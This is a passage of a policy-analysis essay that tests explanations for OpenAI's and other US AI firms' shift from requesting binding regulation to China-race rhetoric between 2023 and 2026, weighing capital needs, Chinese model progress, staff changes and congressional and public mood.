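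Race rhetoric and spending rose together from 2023 to 2025. Yearly spending totals fell slightly in 2023 and jumped in 2024, just as OpenAI began its campaign for infrastructure. They therefore only partly support the objection that spending rose throughout the period and should have produced a gradual change in rhetoric rather than a turn. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company filings to build a more consistent measure, which includes new finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases). On that measure, spending grew about 70 percent a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

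Still, annual spending totals cannot explain why OpenAI dropped its support for binding federal rules between August 2024 and early 2025 rather than six months earlier or later. Lobbying budgets and the quality of Chinese models also grew each year, so rising spending alone does not show that the need for capital changed the rhetoric. Improving models may also have driven both the spending and the rhetoric. On the day of the White House meeting, OpenAI released a new model that could do some human-like reasoning, and such progress made larger data centres more attractive.

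OpenAI's position changed more abruptly than the industry's. In March 2024, a news report described Stargate as a 5-gigawatt project that OpenAI might build with Microsoft, its largest investor. The two companies then drifted apart, partly because of friction over how fast Microsoft was building data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics. By the end of the year, OpenAI was looking for data centres more actively itself and asking the government for funding and regulatory help. A company that stops relying on one rich partner suddenly has to persuade many more people, even if its need for computing grows smoothly. This could explain why OpenAI's race rhetoric intensified in the second half of 2024, though no published document records executives making that connection.

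The need for capital also explains less about the start of the period. Altman mentioned China to the Senate in May 2023, before anyone reported his plan to raise money for chips. Fundraising may therefore have turned an argument he already knew into one of OpenAI's main arguments.

### Companies that could pay for themselves

OpenAI depended on outside capital far more than Google, Meta or Microsoft, which could pay for most of their data centres from existing businesses. In 2025 Google spent $91.5 billion, Meta $72.2 billion and Microsoft $118 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Stargate's plan averaged $125 billion a year, more than any of the three spent. The $175 billion in global funds was more than OpenAI's value, but it would not have covered one year of the hyperscalers' spending at the 2024 rate. If the need for capital drives race rhetoric,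 OpenAI should have adopted it earlier and more strongly than they did.

OpenAI's statement on the White House meeting of September 2024 pointed to China's investments in infrastructure. The same day, Google's Ruth Porat said that a robust energy supply was crucial to American leadership, and her published comments did not mention China. Microsoft and Anthropic declined to comment. Google also wanted more electricity and a better grid, so a need for power was evidently not enough to make a company bring up China. The difference is consistent with OpenAI's greater need for money.

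This comparison rests on one statement from each of two companies. Porat may have been more cautious for reasons unrelated to finance. The White House had also chosen American leadership as the meeting's theme, so both companies were partly echoing their host. But OpenAI made the same argument in its document on 5-gigawatt centres, its letter and its November blueprint, all within about two months, and it wrote them to persuade officials rather than to answer a question. On this evidence, OpenAI used race rhetoric more strongly than Google in 2024. It probably also started earlier than Google, although lobbyists for unnamed companies were already warning Congress about an arms race at the start of that year.

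The prediction does much worse on binding rules:

| Company | Dependence on outside capital | Position on binding rules, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Opposed SB 1047, then proposed voluntary testing |
| Anthropic | High | Judged SB 1047 probably beneficial and kept asking for mandatory tests |
| Google | Low | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal preemption |
| Meta | Low | Opposed SB 1047 |

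Anthropic also relied on investors, including Amazon and Google, and its chief executive attended the same White House meeting, but it kept asking for rules. Google and Meta needed much less outside money, yet they opposed SB 1047. Dependence on outside capital may have made resisting rules more tempting for OpenAI, but it does not distinguish the companies that resisted them from those that wanted them.

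### Whether investors wanted fewer rules

A company that needs capital would drop its support for licensing if investors disliked licences, but it is not obvious that they do. OpenAI argued in its January 2025 summary that "straightforward, predictable rules" could encourage investment. Investors can plan for the cost of a known test more easily than for a sudden ban after an accident. If the critics of 2023 were right that licences shut out start-ups, licensing would also protect existing investments in large developers.

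A licensing agency could delay a model after investors had paid for its training. Liability would also worry investors, especially if it grew with the size of the investment. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a training run could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first violation. However, none of the reasons OpenAI gave for opposing the bill concerned its investors.

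Investors most plausibly want certainty about which rules will apply. That would give a company reason to prefer one national standard to fifty state laws, and OpenAI did ask for a national standard. In his October 2025 letter, Lehane complained of "regulatory uncertainty created by some state-based liability regimes" and proposed that companies that cooperate with federal testers be exempt from state laws on frontier model safety.

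The need for capital would not give OpenAI a reason to oppose binding federal rules, which could also provide regulatory certainty. Yet Lehane warned that federal regulation should not "outpace consensus-based standards", and cooperation with the testers would be voluntary. So the need for capital can explain OpenAI's hostility to state laws better than its loss of interest in federal ones, which is better explained by the change of government.

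### More spending and more support for rules in 2026

As of February 2026, Alphabet planned to spend nearly $185 billion on capital projects that year, about twice as much as in 2025, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Angelo, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the total for those three companies and Microsoft at about $650 billion.

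OpenAI nevertheless became more willing to discuss regulation. Semafor's *Debatable* reported that in April Altman published a blueprint for how the government should regulate AI to reduce its risks. Semafor also reported that by June the company was encouraging important states to pass matching laws that would together form a national framework. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman recalled that when he testified in 2023 he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI. He criticised both "doomerism" and blind optimism.

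OpenAI did not become quieter about rules as its spending rose, which suggests that the need for capital is not enough to keep a company from supporting them. The capital explanation could still hold if the company needed goodwill from a different audience than before. In June, Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss the senator's plan for the public to take half the equity of the leading AI companies. Supporting regulation may protect investors from such a proposal better than a speech about China would. Share listings expected in 2026 may also have given companies a reason to reassure future shareholders.

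That answer is plausible, but it changes the explanation. The original explanation was that the need for capital led companies to talk about China and stop asking for licences. The revised version is that it leads them to say whatever will keep money and permits coming, which could be almost anything. The revised version makes a definite prediction only if we can tell beforehand whose support a company needs and what that person wants to hear. OpenAI's pitch in September 2024 comes close to meeting this condition, because the company needed Washington's approval for foreign money and large power supplies, and officials had announced that they wanted to keep America ahead in AI. OpenAI's return to supporting rules in 2026 is harder to predict this way, because the White House, voters and some senators wanted different things that year.

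## Competition from Chinese AI developers

The explanations based on capture, bills, the election and capital all treat talk of China as a means to something else, such as avoiding a rule or raising money. The executives themselves could give a simpler account, in which Chinese developers caught up and American companies warned of a race because there was one. This argument has four steps:

1. In 2023 American models were far ahead, so American companies could accept rules that slowed them a little.
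2. During 2024 and early 2025, Chinese developers closed most of the gap.
3. A delay of a few months matters little to a company that leads by years, but it could cost a company a lead of a few months.
4. So an executive who sincerely asked for rules in 2023 could sincerely oppose them in 2025.

Researchers have measured the gap, so the first two steps can be checked. For the last step to hold, the rhetoric must also have changed after the gap did or at the same time.

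### How far behind the Chinese models were

The best-known estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI systems comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Abiri relies on it when he writes that the gap fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The Index compared the ratings of the top American and Chinese models in January 2024 and February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. These votes determine each model's rating.

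A percentage gap in a chess-style rating is hard to interpret. If the leading model scores about 1,300, a nine percent gap is nearly 120 points, and voters would prefer that model about two times in three. A two percent gap is 26 points, and they would prefer it about 54 percent of the time. So people asking their own questions, many of them fairly easy, went from rating the best Chinese models clearly worse to rating them almost as good.

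The same edition of the Index compared scores on standard tests. The American lead, in percentage points, shrank on all four of these:

| Test | Subject | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions that include images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

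Part of this convergence is an artefact of the tests. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores have little room to rise, and a slower rival eventually looks equal. Developers can also train models to do well on a well-known test.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to reach the level of the best American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, and every model at the frontier was American. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a Chinese model could match an American one in user votes and still trail by half a year on difficult problems. In February 2026 Altman called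 the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and said they were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

The second step of the argument therefore holds well on Stanford's measure but less well on Epoch's, which shows a lead of several months that never closed. On either measure, the lead was short enough for the third step to matter. A rule that slowed American development by one month would use up a seventh of a seven-month lead. But if a rule only required a company to pass a test before release, the company could keep training its next model while it waited, so it would lose sales rather than its technical lead.

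Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that if a lead disappears within months whatever a country does, giving up safety rules to protect it achieves very little. The shrinking gap gave companies a reason to worry, but it did not determine which policies they asked for.

### Chip controls and DeepSeek

Washington was treating China as a rival in AI before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022, seven months before Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls these export controls unilateral and extraterritorial, because they also apply to foreign companies that use American technology. It describes how a general concern about AI misuse in 2021 and 2022 narrowed to a concern about China. Some officials and advisers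 believed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a permanent advantage.

DeepSeek, a laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model on December 26, 2024. It had trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 US export limits and that the US government banned from sale to China a year later. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at less than $6 million, which excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips. On January 20, 2025, it published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for its chips.

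Analysts disagree on what DeepSeek's success shows about the controls. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, argued that they work, and quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his problem was the chip ban and had never been money. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both may be right, since a laboratory short of chips has good reason to use them efficiently but still can't run as many experiments as its rivals.

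American officials and companies used DeepSeek to support different policies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks said that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies and that R1 showed Trump was right to repeal it. Trump had promised the repeal in 2023 and signed it on the day R1 was released, so it could hardly have been a response to the model.

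OpenAI wrote in its March 2025 submission to the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the submission, which mentions the country in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. It had been making the argument about data centres since the previous autumn. It also asked for limits on the use of Chinese models, and DeepSeek probably did prompt that request, since few people in Washington had worried about such models before January.

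Anthropic's Dario Amodei used DeepSeek to argue for tighter chip controls. In an essay published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, he wrote that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost fit a long-running decline in training costs. That gap is close to Epoch's average lag. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Controls would also hold back one of Anthropic's competitors. But Amodei had already proposed much the same policy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay that called for allied democracies to develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips.

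Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks agreed that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

Almost every party therefore concluded from DeepSeek that the country should do what that party already wanted. New evidence often strengthens an old opinion, so this does not prove bad faith, but it suggests that DeepSeek mainly made existing requests more persuasive. OpenAI's proposal for voluntary testing, which probably predates R1, fits this pattern.

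### Warnings that came before the rival models

Some of the most striking warnings about China date from before modern chatbots, when Chinese models were weak. This suggests that the rhetoric did not simply follow Chinese progress in AI.

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Landymore's summary of the account in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman said "I've heard things" when officials asked for his source. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence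 of such a programme.

Landymore's summary includes no reply from OpenAI to this claim. The company disputed another story in the same article, about a 2017 "countries plan". Greg Brockman allegedly proposed that OpenAI enrich itself by playing powers such as China and Russia against one another. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, OpenAI called that description "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. *The New Yorker* said it had reviewed documents from the time, and that executives dropped the plan only after employees talked of quitting.

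All these accounts come from one investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence, and the judgment of Altman's motive is an official's opinion. Altman may have believed what he had heard. But if the report is accurate, he was using the Chinese threat to seek public money six years before he called for licensing, when no Chinese laboratory had a model that could have alarmed him. That fits the explanation based on capital much better than the one based on Chinese progress.

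Like Altman, Mark Zuckerberg made the argument early. Testifying to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. He was defending a social media company and wasn't discussing frontier models, but this was still race rhetoric in the strict sense, because he used competition with China to argue against regulation. By 2023 he was asking for AI regulation, so at least in Meta's case, the later turn to race rhetoric was partly a return to an old argument.

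Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, observed that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race, and warned that this description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I*, wrote that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were improving rapidly with help from their government. In April 2023, a month before Altman's first Senate hearing, Chatham House (2023) listed the idea of a race among the dominant assumptions in AI policy.

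| Date | Chinese AI at the time | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A state plan to lead the world by 2030 | Altman reportedly tells officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| 2018 | Strong consumer technology companies | Zuckerberg warns that restrictions would help Chinese rivals |
| May 2023 | Models well behind American ones | Altman asks for licences but says an agency could let China move faster |
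| July 2024 | Gap narrowing; strong open models | Altman leads an op-ed with the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI |
| November 2024 | Gap narrowing further | OpenAI warns that capital will go to Chinese-backed projects |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 close to the frontier | OpenAI refers to China throughout its submission |

DeepSeek's breakthrough can't have started the race rhetoric, because every statement in the table but the last came before it, and its impact was too surprising for companies to have anticipated. In its 2024 report, a congressional commission on relations with China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. In early December 2024, three weeks before DeepSeek released V3, Altman responded to JD Vance's suspicion that big companies wanted regulation for their own benefit by talking about the American innovation economy and the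 country's position in the world, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The gradual improvement of Chinese models is harder to rule out as a cause. Their progress was public, and by the summer of 2024 specialists were ranking Chinese open models among the best. The China argument also became more prominent as the gap narrowed, which is consistent with executives responding to Chinese progress.

The content of the warnings fits this explanation less well, since OpenAI's documents of late 2024 barely mentioned Chinese models. Other warnings concerned theft. In March 2024 Marc Andreessen compared AGI to the atomic bomb and argued that American laboratories were too poorly secured to keep it from Chinese spies, according to Fortune (2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) later claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated all of these laboratories. People who fear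 theft have little reason to wait for a strong Chinese model before warning about China. They also have reason to want binding security rules for American companies, since China may obtain technology that those companies build quickly and guard badly.

### The dispute over whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who wrote the 2018 paper with Cave, has since gone much further. The 2018 paper accepted that talk of a race also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambition to lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his later conclusion that the race story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He is referring to the story that China is racing the United States to build AI far beyond human ability and would use it to dominate the world permanently.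 Amadori and colleagues quote him granting that AI might someday let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes the claim that China is already acting on that belief.

Much of the supporting evidence concerns what the Chinese government has planned and funded. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, notes that China's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something for which the country will "explore development paths". Beijing has also not tried to concentrate the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy typical of the nuclear arms race is missing. The Wire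 China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) also contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had sold data services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in June 2024 urging the United States to outbuild China, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

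However, an argument that benefits its author may still be correct, and self-interest doesn't explain everyone who spread the idea. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to people from research institutes concerned with catastrophic risk, some of them funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Most of these people had no company to promote. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder and has close links with Anthropic.

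Analysts who think the competition is real can point to evidence. In 2017, China's government announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and OpenAI's warning of a party "determined to overtake us by 2030" was a harsher version of that goal. University of Technology Sydney (2025) reported that China accounted for more than 70 percent of the world's AI patent filings and that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip was comparable to top American chips. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, however, and the same analysis found that the United States still led in highly cited research. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the rivalry as a snowball, with American controls and Chinese retaliation each provoking more of the other.

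The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies spend little by American standards. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This may mean that China is not trying very hard to reach AGI, but it may also mean that the chip controls work. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that relying on ever more computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Such a laboratory could want AGI as much as OpenAI does and still spend far less. A government that was seriously racing also might not announce it, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public".

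Much of the disagreement comes from the word "race". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory, in which one country gains a decisive weapon, from an economic one, which is more like securing a supply of oil. There is strong evidence of economic competition in chips, patents and exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is directed at the military race, and the evidence that China is pursuing that one is much weaker. Companies rarely say which they mean, and the ambiguity helps them because they can cite real commercial competition while invoking the danger of losing a war.

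Both sides also agree that American warnings could help create the competition they describe. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. If so, later Chinese efforts would not show that the warnings were accurate when executives first made them.

### Whether real competition changed the message

Even if Chinese developers were serious rivals by 2025, as the measurements suggest, that may not be why American companies changed their message. A company might have warned of China anyway, for money or to defeat a bill, and found more people willing to believe it once DeepSeek became famous.

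Fear of China can explain why an AI company talks about China, but it does not by itself explain why the company stops asking for rules. Every American developer faced the same Chinese models, and Anthropic, which treated the rivalry as urgent, still wanted mandatory tests.

A company that feared Chinese models above all should want Chinese developers to have fewer advanced chips, as Anthropic has consistently requested. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, resisted tighter export controls. Meta also funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 warning that the United States was in an AI race with China, and whose chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Meta may have agreed with Sacks that controls backfire, and a trade group doesn't speak for each member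 on every issue. Still, these positions suggest that some companies invoked the race mainly to argue for fewer rules at home.

NonZero Newsletter suggests testing whether lobbying goals drive the alarm about China by asking a chatbot to rank companies on how much they stress the threat and how ambitiously they lobby. If lobbying goals do drive the alarm, the companies that stress the threat most should also lobby most ambitiously. Even with better data, the result would be hard to interpret, because an executive who sincerely feared China would also lobby harder.

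The events of 2026 are also evidence that Chinese competition alone was not enough to cause the turn to race rhetoric. In February, Altman described Chinese companies as near the frontier. He had no less reason to worry about them than in 2025, yet OpenAI published proposals for regulating AI in April. Zuckerberg faced the same rivals, but in August he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

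## Changes inside OpenAI and the fading of the 2023 alarm

Bills, elections, investors and Chinese rivals all put pressure on OpenAI from outside. Some commentators instead attribute its change in message to changes in personnel. The board tried and failed to remove Altman, safety researchers left, and a veteran political strategist took over public policy. Others argue that companies no longer gained much by asking for rules once the alarm that followed ChatGPT had passed and Congress had shown that it would not legislate.

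### Who left and who arrived

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and he was back within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. In March 2024, after a law firm finished reviewing the firing, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, as Fortune (2024) reported.

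In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and Sutskever was one of the directors who had fired Altman. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. A week later, Fortune (2024) described the company as on the brink of civil war, with several prominent insiders accusing it of abandoning its principles.

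Chris Lehane's influence is harder to date. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, that he had contacted Altman to offer advice after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kachwala (2024), in *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpeanAI, The Information reports*, relayed a March 2024 report that he had been consulting for Altman for more than a year, including during the board crisis. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, writes that Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works. By August he had replaced Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official who led OpenAI's policy work in 2023 and sat behind Altman when he proposed licences.

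| Date | Change inside OpenAI | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Lehane is reportedly advising Altman | |
| May 2023 | Makanju leads policy | Altman asks for licences and mentions China |
| November 2023 | Board fires Altman, then takes him back | |
| Early 2024 | Lehane joins | |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave | |
| July 25, 2024 | | Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI |
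| August 21, 2024 | | Kwon opposes SB 1047 but supports federal rules |
| August 30, 2024 | Press reports Lehane's promotion to head of global policy | |
| January and February 2025 | Lehane is chief global affairs officer | Blueprints propose voluntary testing |

### Whether the new staff changed the message

New people can explain the new language only if they had influence before it appeared. The board crisis came early enough to fit this explanation, but nobody has tied it to a particular policy statement. Lapowsky calls it a turning point in OpenAI's leadership and strategy. In a passage quoted in Marcus (2025), *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that the company has become more commercial and more secretive. Such a company might well find licences less attractive. Yet nine months after the crisis, Kwon still wrote that OpenAI supported federal regulation.

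The departures of May 2024 could have removed people who would have resisted a change, but safety researchers did not write OpenAI's policy positions, and many colleagues who shared their views stayed. According to Lapowsky, when some employees wanted to sign the September 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, Kwon sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wished. Some employees therefore still disagreed with the company after the resignations, but they did not change its position.

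Some later departures look more like effects of the new policy. Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left in October 2024 and complained of limits on what he could publish. A former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence was part of the reason some safety-focused staff left, but that claim comes from one anonymous source. Lapowsky's article discloses that its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Encode, a group that OpenAI subpoenaed.

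Asked about the departures, Lehane told Albergotti that OpenAI had grown in a year from about 700 people to almost 2,000. By his figures, nearly two thirds of the staff had arrived since the autumn of 2023. Hiring alone could have diluted much of the company's earlier outlook, even if no one had resigned, though most new employees had no say in what OpenAI told Congress.

Lehane did not introduce the China argument. Altman used it in the Senate while Makanju ran policy, and if *The New Yorker*'s reporting is right, he had used it in private since 2017. Lehane's promotion also came too late to explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) appeared ten days after Kwon's letter, and OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane officially took the policy role. He had already worked there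 for months, however, so he could have influenced the decision before his promotion.

His contribution is easier to see that autumn. On October 30 he told Albergotti that the whole subject came down to whether "democratic AI is going to prevail over autocratic AI". He compared the moment to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which built the postwar financial system around the dollar, and said that countries in Africa and the Middle East would have to choose between the United States and China. He also proposed economic zones to speed up energy projects, and estimated that the United States would need 50 gigawatts for AI by 2030. Two weeks later, OpenAI asked for such zones in its infrastructure blueprint and warned about Chinese-backed projects. Altman had already contrasted the two kinds of AI in his July op-ed, so Lehane probably turned an existing theme into a campaign.

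The proposal for voluntary testing did follow his promotion. He was advocating a new policy proposal in January 2025 when Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy; CES Shows Not Everything Needs AI*, asked whether OpenAI would loosen its content moderation as Meta had. The timing is consistent with both him and the new president having contributed to the retreat from binding rules.

Judging by his record, Lehane probably did not arrive with a fixed opinion about regulation. If the report that Kachwala passed on is accurate, he was advising Altman before the 2023 request for licences, and in October 2024 he still praised that request as a sign of Altman's character. He held the policy job when he called for mandatory rules in September 2026, and he still held it that November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). A new head of communications did not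 bring OpenAI back to supporting rules either, because that post was empty for ten months until November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*).

A friend and former colleague described him differently to Lapowsky, as a man who never just tells people what they want to hear and would say outright that he didn't want regulation. That may describe his manner more than his beliefs. The reporting shows a clearer change in how OpenAI fought its opponents than in what it wanted. Lehane had helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat hostile candidates in 2024, and Leading the Future, the network that spent millions against Alex Bores, copied that model with his input. OpenAI also subpoenaed non-profit groups that opposed its restructuring plan, although it says its lawyers, not Lehane, ran that effort.

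OpenAI may also have changed its policy chief because its strategy had changed. The former employee said that the company moved Makanju to a less prominent job against her wishes, and OpenAI declined to comment. If the former employee is right, someone above Makanju had already decided to run policy differently. The change of staff would look more like a cause of the new strategy if there were evidence that she argued for keeping the licensing proposal and lost, but no such evidence is public.

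Personnel changes at OpenAI also cannot explain what other companies did. Meta wrote against SB 1047 in June 2024, two months before Lehane's promotion, and Google opposed the bill without any comparable upheaval. Even at OpenAI, Altman remained the main speaker, testifying in both 2023 and 2025. Marcus, who told senators in 2023 that Altman was sincere, now thinks he probably shouldn't have believed him, and calls him "phenomenal at reading the room". If Marcus is right, changes in Altman's audience explain his shift better than changes in OpenAI's staff.

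### How Congress lost interest

In 2023 Congress was receptive to requests for AI rules. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI, called Insight Forums, between September 13 and December 6. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg attended the first, where Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. He said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. The eighth forum dealt partly with "doomsday scenarios". A few days before the first forum, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework that would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to get licences.

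On May 15, 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap based on the forums. Its most specific proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development. The senators left legislation to the Senate's committees and asked them, among many other things, to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release. They did not propose a licensing agency. Democrats still controlled the Senate, so Trump's victory cannot explain this caution. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without requiring frontier developers to obtain a licence or pass a test.

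The next Congress was even less interested. In May 2025, two years after he testified beside Altman, Marcus wrote that almost nothing they had discussed had happened and that officials no longer expressed worry about AI's risks. At Cruz's hearing that month, Thezvi noticed almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of human extinction, though he expected the mood to change again.

The dates fit the argument that asking for rules stopped being useful to companies. A company that asks for a law while legislators are drafting one can hope to shape the draft and earn some goodwill, but it can expect much less once they stop. The roadmap came three months before Kwon's letter, and Congress adjourned just as OpenAI was turning to voluntary tests.

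However, giving up on legislation would explain why a company went quiet, not why Altman was openly opposing mandatory approval by May 2025. OpenAI could also still benefit from asking for federal rules. While Congress did nothing, the company could support federal law at little risk and cite it as a reason to reject California's bill. Anthropic saw the same inaction as a reason to accept the state bill.

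### Whether public concern fell

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The results below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | ChatGPT is two weeks old |
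| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | Asks for licences |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | Opposes SB 1047, supports federal rules |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | Proposes voluntary testing |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Encourages states to pass matching laws |

Public concern about AI, at least as Pew measures it, rose 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release and then stayed where it was. Changes of a point or two are too small to tell from sampling error. This measure of concern therefore cannot explain why OpenAI changed its message, because the company moved away from binding rules and back towards them while concern hardly changed.

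Public alarm about AI does not appear to have faded. The overall level of concern was steady, but the trend differed by age. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, while concern among younger adults kept rising and reached 55 percent in 2026. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

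Pew's question is about daily life and does not mention catastrophes, and it does not measure how much people think about AI or whether it affects their vote. People can stay worried about AI but stop writing to their senators, so public attention may have fallen in 2024 and 2025 even though concern did not. There are signs that attention rose in 2026. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found growing support for making AI a priority in Washington, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. Two thirds of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, as did 61 percent of Republicans.

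Other polls from the autumn of 2026 show strong concern but no trend. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

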